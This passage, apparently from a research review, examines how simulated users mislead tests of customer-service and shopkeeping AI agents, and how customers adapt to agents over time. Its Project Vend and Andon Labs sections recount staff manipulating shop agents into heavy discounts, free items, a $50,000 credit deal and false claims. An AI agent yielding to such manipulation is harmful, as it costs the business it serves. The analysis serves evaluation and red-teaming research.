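With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. In simulation, the success rate averaged 50% over the 18 tasks, so the simulation overestimated success by about 5 points on average. GPT-4o's simulated success rate of 67.8% is not the right comparison because it covers the full set, which contains more easy tasks. The errors at particular levels of difficulty were much larger. On tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

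Part of the first difference is probably chance. A task that succeeds 30% of the time with simulated customers has a 17% probability of failing five times in a row. Tasks chosen because they failed every time would therefore tend to do better when rerun, even with the same simulated customer. Chance explains the second difference less easily, because tasks with middling results would, if anything, rise towards the 68% average when rerun. But each level contains only three tasks, so neither figure is strong evidence about hard or moderate tasks in general.

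### Which customers the simulation represents

Seshadri and colleagues divided the US participants, based on self-reports, into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They measured the simulation's error for each group by averaging the absolute differences between the simulated and human success rates at each difficulty level.

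| US participants | Agent's success rate | Simulation's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, partly because errors in opposite directions at different levels cancel out. For AAVE speakers it is more than 10 points too high. The difference in success between the groups remained after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English.

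An overall success rate can hide such a difference. Suppose a quarter of a shop's customers spoke AAVE, the rest spoke Standard American English, and the study's rates applied. The true overall success rate would be 47.8%, so a simulation giving 50% would look accurate even though it badly overstated how well the agent served AAVE speakers.

The agent's success rates with young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulation's average error was largest for India, at 18.9 points, the same as for young AAVE speakers.

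### Do simulated users make agents look better?

Both studies found that simulated customers usually make an agent look somewhat better on average. They differ on hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the agent look worse. The studies used different agents and tasks, and they defined difficulty differently. Zhou and colleagues averaged results over all their simulators, so a run of bad luck is much less likely to put a task among the hardest.

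Studies disagree about how simulated users differ from people. Zhou and colleagues describe them as too wordy, but in the retail study GPT-4o's customers wrote 13.4 words per turn, close to the human average. They were still about twice as likely as people to use polite phrases or ask questions. Simulated and human conversations differed more in why they failed. The retail researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures could focus on correcting the agent's tool calls and overlook its trouble with customers who leave out much of what they want.

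Both studies paid participants to play assigned customers, so even the human baseline lacks real stakes. A customer with a broken air purifier has more reason to persist, complain or give up than a participant who is paid the same whether or not the agent grants a refund. This difference could make the human success rate too high or too low. Participants may also cause failures by forgetting a condition in their brief, whereas real customers know what they want. Such failures probably make the human success rate too low.

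Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 check the quality of the role-play and kept only the conversations that passed. This may have removed some confused or careless customers, whom a real shop would still have to serve. So although the figures of 63.6% and 45.2% are better substitutes for deployment rates than results from simulation alone, they are not deployment rates. At Nubank, one version of the bank's agent looked worse in simulation than it did with real customers.

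### Changing the instructions

Simulated customers are too polite and reveal too much, but prompting them to act more like people can reduce one difference while widening another. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a prompt that asked for gradual disclosure, varied tone, uncertainty and frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

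A change to the simulated user can also reduce error for one group and increase it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite, the simulation's average error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

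Instructions about mood are particularly unreliable. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models played a τ-bench customer described in the brief as extremely distraught. Llama 3 wrote stage directions with sobs and choked-back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. Removing all such instructions from the retail briefs raised the agent's success rate with all six simulating models, by up to 16.7 points. Some of the test's difficulty had therefore come from exaggerated acting, and the amount depended on the simulating model.

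### Profiles of real users

RealUserSim replaces invented personalities with profiles of 7,275 ChatGPT users, which Zhu and colleagues built from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Each profile lists instructions such as "use 'hmm' to indicate hesitation", with examples from that person's messages. The examples show the model how strongly to apply each instruction, which the instruction alone doesn't.

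To test the profiles, the researchers recreated 600 real conversations with and without them, after removing any examples taken from the conversation being recreated. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five traits. The overall match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. This understates how much the profiles helped on four of the traits, because the fifth, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time either way. The average for the other four rose from 7% to 33%, so even with profiles, the simulated users failed to match the real ones on those traits about two-thirds of the time.

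With these profiles in τ-bench, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4.1 fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail ones. The change ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3, depending on the simulating model. Without a comparison to human participants, a lower score does not show that the simulation became more accurate. The individual failures are more informative. One terse customer asked to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Another demanded a refund in capitals when the brief called for compensation, and the agent took this as a request to cancel. But in a third case the fault lay with the simulated user, a hesitant customer who accepted a cancellation that the brief said to refuse.

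Adding detail to a user profile does not always help. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated and human judgements of assistants and found that a profile of the user's interaction style worked best for mathematics tutoring, while a full profile worked best for writing documents. Fuller profiles made the simulated users follow the interaction style less well. WildChat's users are also mostly young and educated, and they were talking to a chatbot rather than contacting a shop about a wrong order.

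### Does a simulated shopper get frustrated?

A simulator that matches people's behaviour with the current agent may not match it once the agent changes. ConvApparel tests this. Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two agents. One agent was helpful, while the other misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched the catalogue badly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration score was 0.06 with the helpful agent and 0.16 with the unhelpful one.

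In Google's summary of their work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe comparing a simulator that had only written instructions with two that used human data. One looked up three similar human conversations before each message, and the other was a Gemini model trained further on human shoppers' messages. In the main test, both had human data only from conversations with a good agent, then talked to a bad one. Both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient, even though one instruction was about quitting when annoyed.

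This result is encouraging, because simulated users trained on logs can otherwise keep reproducing the old agent's results. But the study tried only one kind of bad agent. Also, a language model scored the simulated shoppers' frustration by reading the transcripts. Its ratings correlated only weakly with what human shoppers said they had felt (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement), and human readers did no better. The test therefore covers frustration that shows in the text, and may miss the annoyance of a shopper who stays polite but decides never to come back. The human participants also knew they were trying an experimental prototype that might work badly, which probably made them more forgiving than real shoppers.

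A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and one that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 92%. This kind of test is too strict for choosing between simulators, because it flagged nearly every conversation from all three simulators as simulated, including those from the two that had reacted to the bad agent much as people did.

### Information that the agent has to earn

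Another group of simulators controls what the user reveals. The simplest rule is to answer only what the agent asks. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question precisely matches it. This rewards agents that ask good questions, but it overcorrects, because real customers often volunteer details, though fewer than GPT-4o does.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, make disclosure depend on how the agent behaves. They specify in full a mechanism that *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots for emotional companionship, introduced in outline. Each simulated person has a list of things they might say, graded from surface facts through feelings to deep vulnerabilities. A hidden level from 0 to 4 limits how deep the conversation can go:

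- Accurately naming the person's feeling, without judging it or rushing to advice, raises the level to 2.
- Keeping this up for at least two consecutive exchanges raises it to 3.
- Responding well when the person then shares a feeling raises it to 4, which opens the deepest material.
- Judging or lecturing lowers the level by one, and the person becomes guarded about whatever they were about to say.

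Reaching a level allows the person to disclose something but does not require it, so an agent cannot extract everything by going through the steps. To teach a model this behaviour, the researchers generated conversations in which a second model classified each of the agent's messages and a fixed rule updated the level. They needed generated conversations because the real ones contained few examples of how people open up to a good listener; raters had judged the companion agent good in only 2.28% of them.

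When Liu, He and colleagues removed the details of the gates from the training data, the ranking of 12 companion systems changed more than it did when they repeated the test, although no single system's score changed detectably. When they used GPT-5.1 with instructions as the simulated user, the ranking barely changed but every score rose. That setup could still help someone choose between systems, but it would overstate how good each one is.

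The full simulator's scores correlated at 0.993 with CompanionBench's published ranking. That ranking also comes from simulated conversations of the same design, so the correlation shows that the test is repeatable, but it doesn't show that real people would rank the systems in the same order.

### Why a stronger model may not help

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with what the other person wants. Realistic users often leave things out, stick to their purpose and stop without saying thanks. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could keep to the user's role. A model playing the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o left the user's role and answered its own question about 61% of the time, compared with about 20% for the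 smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was also more likely to drop its question when the assistant suggested another topic.

In the Carnegie Mellon results, stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. OpenAI's models were the exception, rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

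Training a model to write like a user can help more than using a larger model. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 was not much better at passing for a real user than an 8-billion-parameter model without such training. A model of that size outperformed GPT-5 after being rewarded for writing messages that a judge could not tell from a person's.

A simulated user must follow its brief as well as sound like a real user. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and mathematics tasks, the GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They considered the lower score a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance. In the Carnegie Mellon study, however, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing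 itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated briefs.

The same explanation could also apply to the coding and mathematics results. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in its brief, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that were not in the brief, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. An assistant will fail more often when a simulated user leaves out something the task requires, whether or not real users would leave it out.

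## Users who change their behaviour in response to the agent

Simulated customers could match a shop's present customers perfectly and still lead testers to the wrong conclusion about a new agent. Once the agent has handled refunds for a few months, some customers will have noticed which claims it lets through, and others will have heard from friends. Strategic adaptation means that people change their behaviour in response to the agent's to get a better result for themselves. Much of it is honest, such as when a customer learns to put the order number in the first message.

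### How adaptation can reverse a test result

Suppose the refund shop is choosing between two new agents. The strict agent wrongly refuses 8% of eligible requests and wrongly approves 2% of ineligible ones. The lenient agent wrongly refuses 2% and wrongly approves 20%. If 5% of the month's 10,000 requests are ineligible, their errors cost

strict: 9,500 × 0.08 × $10 + 500 × 0.02 × $40 = $8,000

lenient: 9,500 × 0.02 × $10 + 500 × 0.20 × $40 = $5,900.

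The lenient agent wins, and any simulator with a fixed set of customers will favour it, however lifelike those customers are.

Now suppose that the ineligible share rises by one percentage point for each point of wrong approvals, while the total number of requests stays the same. The share becomes 7% under the strict agent and 25% under the lenient one, and the costs become

strict: 9,300 × 0.08 × $10 + 700 × 0.02 × $40 = $8,000

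lenient: 7,500 × 0.02 × $10 + 2,500 × 0.20 × $40 = $21,500.

The strict agent is now much cheaper. Its cost stays the same because its errors cost an average of 80 cents per request, whether the request is eligible or not. The lenient agent's errors cost 20 cents per eligible request but $8 per ineligible one, so its total depends heavily on the mix of requests. Neither agent's error rates have changed, so a developer could measure all four rates exactly and still choose the wrong agent. Reweighting the test to the shop's current 95:5 mix doesn't help, because each agent will end up with a different mix.

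The one-for-one response is invented, but a much weaker one would also reverse the ranking, since only about 7.7% of the lenient agent's requests need to be ineligible. Other kinds of adaptation could favour the lenient agent. For example, customers whom the strict agent wrongly refuses may shop elsewhere, and the $10 cost of a wrong refusal may not cover all the lost business.

A live trial with real customers can also mislead if it ends too soon. Suppose that under the lenient agent the ineligible share moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 25% each month. In the first month the share is still 5% and the lenient agent costs $5,900, so a one-month trial would pick it. In the second month the share is 9% and the cost is $9,020.

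### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they used statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, describes the standard model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers that summarise how people and firms behave. Forecasters estimated θ from past data, changed *x*, and ran the model forward. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If λ describes the policy, the simulation needs θ(λ), and data from a period with one policy give its value only for that policy.

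His best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers see the price of their own goods rise before they can tell whether all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. In Lucas's simplified model,

output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

As long as average inflation stays steady, higher inflation reliably goes with higher output in the data. If a government then raises inflation permanently to exploit this link, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

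The equation forecasts well until someone uses it to choose a new policy. Lucas therefore argued that a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Similarly, reproducing the current agent's logs is no evidence that a simulated customer can be used to compare agents, because those logs record how customers responded to only one agent.

The error can be large. Lucas calculated how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' short-run spending. In the extreme cases, the effect was about seven times larger when firms expected the credit to be temporary than when they expected it to last, because a temporary credit gives them a reason to buy now. In a more realistic case, it was about 4.5 times larger.

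Lucas thought people's responses could be forecast when they understood the policy and past data covered similar rules. A shop that has used several agents of varying leniency can estimate how the share of refund requests that are ineligible changes with leniency. If a new agent can do something no earlier agent could, such as pay refunds without a return, the shop has no past data on how customers respond to it.

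Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) make a similar argument about online platforms in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. Developers often assume that a user's reaction depends on what the user sees and not on the algorithm that chose it, which Cen and colleagues call the exogeneity assumption. Their counterexample is Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept, because they have learned that the algorithm does not penalise them. A simulator trained on these cancellations would wrongly predict that drivers will always refuse such rides.

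A user responds to a message or recommendation *Z* with behaviour *B* with probability *q*(*B*|*Z*). Replaying an old conversation assumes that *q* stays the same when the agent changes. In Cen and colleagues' model, users choose *q* after seeing how the platform works, so the platform can draw wrong conclusions about one algorithm from data collected under another. The model assumes that users have perfect knowledge of the algorithm, which real customers rarely have.

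### Gain minus cost

Lucas's argument implies that behaviour will change, but a tester also needs to predict how. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the choice as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person whose true features are *x* may then present different features *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the presentation that maximises

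*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 in these units, so the person changes how they present themselves only if doing so costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts academic success. Parents who know the rule can buy books and leave them unread.

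A customer of the refund shop has worn a jacket and wants $40 back. The costs below are invented and include effort, guilt and the risk of being caught. The last two columns each show the customer's gain minus cost.

| What the customer submits | Cost to the customer | Agent accepts any damage claim | Agent requires a photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits wearing it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Claims it arrived damaged | $5 | $35 | −$5 |
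| Makes the claim with a faked photo | $30 | $10 | $10 |

A dishonest customer's best response to the first agent is a false claim, and the best response to the second is a faked photo. The photo requirement stops only people for whom faking a photo costs more than $40. But if the simulated customers come from the first agent's logs, they never fake photos, so a test would suggest that the requirement stops all of this fraud. A good requirement is much harder for dishonest customers to meet than for honest ones, who can easily photograph a jacket that is really torn.

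Hardt and colleagues developed ways of choosing rules that anticipate such responses. They tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. It outperformed a standard classifier even when that estimate was considerably wrong and spammers did only a little gaming. They also warn against relying on secrecy, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Customers, for example, can learn something about a refund agent's rules from every answer it gives.

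### When the agent changes the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general account that doesn't require a theory of why people change. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest, and thereby makes default more likely. Write θ for the deployed system and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once it is in use. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the system's loss on case *Z*, its real expected loss is

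PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A conventional test draws *Z* from the same distribution for every system. In the refund example, θ is the choice of agent, *D*(θ) is the distribution of the month's requests and ℓ is the cost of an error. Each agent can then face requests from customers who have adapted to it or to the other agent.

| Customers have adapted to | Ineligible share | Strict agent's cost | Lenient agent's cost |
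|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 5% | $8,000 | $5,900 |
| The strict agent | 7% | $8,000 | $7,460 |
| The lenient agent | 25% | $8,000 | $21,500 |

In long-term use, the strict agent costs $8,000 and the lenient one $21,500. Suppose the shop uses the strict agent and tests the lenient one on the strict agent's logs. The lenient agent appears to save $540 a month, so the shop switches. Its customers then adapt, the new logs show that the strict agent would cost far less, and the shop switches back. If it keeps relying on its latest logs, it will keep switching between the two.

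Perdomo and colleagues call a system performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other system on the cases that it brings about. Neither refund agent is stable, although the strict one is cheaper once customers have adapted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable system if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the system cause only limited changes in the data. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that a random mixture of models can be stable without any restriction on how the data change in response to the model. A stable system may still be expensive, so the shop should compare costs after customers have adapted.

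The function *D*(θ) depends only on the system currently deployed, so it omits the effects of earlier systems. Customers who learned to cheat the lenient agent would still know how when the strict agent replaced it.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The company Andon Labs has tested shopkeeping agents with both simulated and real customers. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents start with $500 and must stock and price a vending machine. A formula replaces the customers. GPT-4o sets each product's reference price, base sales and price elasticity (how sharply sales fall as the price rises), and these values then stay fixed. Each simulated day, a program adjusts the base sales for price, weekday, month, weather and product variety, then adds random noise. High prices reduce sales, but customers can't ask for a discount or remember that someone else got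 one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. The one person who tried the task for comparison finished with $844.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, at a loss. Customers could message the agent on Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, they persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get lower prices themselves. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

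In *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told PYMNTS that simulated and real-world results differed mainly because human customers could interact with the agent. The article also says AI bots played the simulated customers, but in the published version of Vending-Bench, a language model wrote messages only for the wholesalers.

Comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the loss the customers caused, because the real shop used a different model and sold a wider range of goods. The agent also set prices below cost without doing any research, and it didn't accept an offer of $100 for drinks that it could have bought for $15. Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so they differed from ordinary shoppers from the start, and some of their behaviour wasn't a response to experience.

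Customers did learn from each other at Andon Labs' other machines. By August 2025 the company had installed seven, with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a "happy hour" in which one agent offered everything for $1. One customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked for a thousand of these and persuaded the agent to record $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It later cancelled the happy-hour orders after someone questioned whether the shop could afford them. A simulator that runs each customer separately cannot reproduce this, because the second customer was building on an offer made to the first.

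### What changed in phase two

Anthropic changed several things at once for the second phase of the office experiment. The shop ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Another AI agent managed it in the role of chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

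*Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that after the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A test that counted only discounts would have missed most of this leniency.

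The customers had also changed, so some of the fall in discounts may have happened because fewer people were asking for them. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Someone else claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeping agent accepted this and ended up announcing that a human employee was the new chief executive.

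Eventually the staff made fewer attempts of any kind. Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off, and handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Vending Times, a trade publication, reports that the reporters tried the set-ups from both phases and that their test again produced excessive discounting. A drop in attempts by experienced testers can mean that they are bored, so it is weak evidence that an agent has become harder to exploit.

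Developers have since applied some of these lessons to their simulators. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the additions to the original test. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates 20 machines and uses real data. Its customers prefer well-stocked machines and can decide to buy nothing. But a formula still generates their purchases, so they cannot haggle or tell others about a trick.

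### How quickly real users adapt

Google has measured how users adapt to ads. Showing more ads brings in revenue immediately, but if the ads are poor, users gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate this learning from the immediate effect.

One way to measure how users change their behaviour is to run a long A/B test and then show both groups the same ads. Any difference that remains in how often they click comes from what they learned during the test. But the result is available only after the test ends, which may take months.

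The other method gives results while the test is running. One group sees the new ads for the whole period. Each day, Google also shows them to a fresh random sample of users who normally see the old ads. Both groups see the same ads that day, so a difference in clicks reflects how long each group has been seeing them.

When Google tested ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If half of the eventual change happens in the first month, 29% of it has happened after two weeks and 88% after three months. Google's studies usually lasted about three months. On phones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

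These figures are about attention, and customers might discover a refund loophole much faster or much more slowly. A single social media post could teach it to thousands of them at once.

What users believe about an algorithm can also change how they behave. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) used a purpose-built music player to study how people respond to different information about its recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said they adapt to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it later. A simulated listener that reacts only to the current song would not reproduce this behaviour.

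### Adaptation that helps the agent

Users can also make an agent look better over time. Suppose eligible customers learn which details the refund agents need, and this halves both agents' rates of wrong refusal while the ineligible share stays at 5%. The strict agent's errors then cost $4,200 a month and the lenient agent's $4,950. The strict agent is again cheaper, this time without any increase in cheating. Its customers had more to gain from asking clearly because it was wrongly refusing more of them.

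Cen and colleagues find that strategic users can help a platform when the algorithm stays the same and both sides want similar results. By adjusting their behaviour, users give the platform information it would otherwise miss. Some of Andon Labs' customers helped more directly, by reminding an agent that it was supposed to make a profit. At Anthropic, the agent launched a service for special requests because an employee suggested that it take advance orders.

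When Microsoft researchers analyse live trials, they check whether use of a feature rises or falls over time. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call the effect novelty when people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, and primacy when use grows as people get used to it. A short trial overstates the lasting benefit when there is a novelty effect and understates it when there is a primacy effect.

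Even when users adapt in helpful ways, an agent's score can fall, for example because they bring harder tasks to a better model. Evaluators should therefore track what users ask for as well as how often the agent succeeds.

### Building adaptation into a test

Most simulated customers start every conversation from scratch. *SAGE* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, instructs its simulated customers to keep a consistent level of hostility. Other simulators let users react to the agent within a session. Kim and colleagues check their simulated programmers by replaying sessions with one agent that repeats actions the real programmer objected to and another that avoids them. A faithful simulated programmer should get the work done more easily with the second agent.

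A simulated customer also needs a memory of what worked, a payoff such as the refund minus the effort and risk, and a way to hear about other people's results in order to learn from one month to the next. The shop could then simulate a year with each agent and see how the share of ineligible requests changes. But the designers would have to choose the payoffs and the speed of learning, and those choices largely determine the answer. Reporting costs for a range of learning speeds is therefore more informative than giving one forecast. Simulated cheats may also give up too easily, since language models playing users tend to cooperate too much, which Nakash and colleagues call "benevolence bias".

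A developer can skip the learning process and search directly for the most profitable thing a customer could do. The search tries many ways of presenting a claim, keeps those with the highest gain minus cost, and varies them further. It needs to run over many attempts, because scoring only an adversary's first attempt can hide failures that appear later. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found success rates of 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% over 15 attempts.

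Such a search finds weaknesses but doesn't estimate how many customers will use them. If a story gets ineligible refund requests approved 90% of the time, the shop loses $3,600 a month when 100 of those requests use it and $36,000 when 1,000 do. The search can also miss tricks that its designers didn't think of. Real people also don't always choose the best response. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses people who respond to their own estimate of a rule they cannot see. Customers who wrongly believe that threatening legal action gets a refund will make threats, but the search would discard threats as useless.

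The shop could also pay people to beat the agent, with a bonus for every refund they get wrongly approved. The testers could share notes to build on each other's discoveries, and new testers could join when the first group loses interest. Andon Labs accepts that testing by people trying to fool the agent gives up some realism. Paid testers don't risk losing their accounts or facing prosecution, and they may know far more about language models than most shoppers. The shop can therefore learn little from their success rate about how common fraud will be, and almost nothing from them about how honest customers adapt.

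A staged release shows how quickly actual customers learn. The shop first gives the agent to a small random group, then expands the group if results remain acceptable. To measure learning, the shop could use Google's method, keeping one group on the lenient agent for three months and each day sending that agent a few customers who normally deal with the old one. If 12% of the long-term group's requests are ineligible, compared with 5% of the newcomers' requests, experience with the agent probably explains the difference.

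This comparison fails if tricks spread by word of mouth, because newcomers arrive already knowing them. Both groups might have an ineligible share of 12%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that nobody had learned anything. Assigning whole regions to one agent or the other would capture more of the effect, but with few regions to compare, the estimate would be noisier. A small trial may also attract too little attention for anyone to publish a guide to beating the agent. The shop should keep a few regions on the old agent for some months after the main launch, so that it can distinguish adaptation from a general rise in bad claims.

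## Outcomes the model remembers from its training data

A historical replay tests an agent on past decisions. Each decision has an as-of date, the past date on which the agent is supposed to be deciding. The agent's language model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the cutoff is later than the as-of date, the model may have learned the outcome in training. This is a form of hindsight leakage, which is any information from after the as-of date that reaches the agent. Such information can also arrive through search results, files and records, but cleaning up those inputs cannot remove what the model learned in training.

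Suppose the refund shop replays a request from last March about a kettle that overheated, and the manufacturer recalled that kettle in May. A model trained on later news may approve the refund because of the recall, which had not happened in March. This will happen rarely, because most of the shop's disputes never reach public text. Forecasters and traders face the problem constantly, because the web is full of reports about elections and share prices. In their replays, called backtests, the model predicts an event or trades a share as of a past date, and the tester scores it against what happened.

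Ordinary precautions against hindsight, such as splitting data in time order, don't remove outcomes the model remembers from its training data. A time-ordered split keeps later prices out of the data used to tune the trading system, but it doesn't change what the language model read beforehand. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 trading agents and found that 50 reported using such a split.

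### Memory, evidence and recent knowledge

A test might require a model to forecast, as of June 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. If the model has a 2024 cutoff, its training data may include the official announcement, and it may remember the outcome. Even without the announcement, the data may include that autumn's reports of layoffs and falling orders, which are evidence of the outcome. Both are leakage, because neither was available to a forecaster in June. But the model may also do well because its training data cover early 2023 thoroughly, which is not leakage, because a forecaster in June could have known the same things.

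Models tend to know most about the period just before their training cutoff, and their knowledge grows stale as questions move further past it. Scores can therefore fall over time even if the model has never seen any of the outcomes. This legitimate advantage on earlier questions, which Zhang and Stadie (2026) call "recency" in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, is easy to mistake for leakage.

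### What a partial leak is worth

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability *P* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*P* − *Y*)².

Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Zhang and Stadie treat a leak as a pull on the forecast. Let *P*_hon be the forecast that the model would make from legitimate knowledge alone, and let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the pull towards the true outcome. The model then answers

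*P* = (1 − *w*) *P*_hon + *w* *Y*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*P*_hon − *Y*). If *b*₀ = (*P*_hon − *Y*)² is the honest error, the leaked forecast has an error of (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the leak has improved the score by

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ *w*(2 − *w*).

For an event that happened and an honest forecast of 0.4, the honest error is 0.36 and the formula gives these results.

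| Pull *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a partial memory of the outcome moves a model's forecast halfway to the correct answer, its squared error falls by three quarters. The model's score can therefore be badly wrong even if it doesn't remember the answer outright.

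The effect of a remembered outcome on the score depends as much on the error the model would have made without the memory as on how strongly the memory pulls the forecast. Suppose a model that remembers none of the outcomes gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events, and 90 of them happen. Its average score is 0.09, and nearly all of that comes from the ten events that did not happen. If it half remembers the outcomes of just those ten (*w* = 0.5), the average falls to 0.029. If it instead perfectly remembers ten of the events that did happen, the average falls only to 0.089. The number of leaked questions is therefore a poor measure of how much the leak distorts the score.

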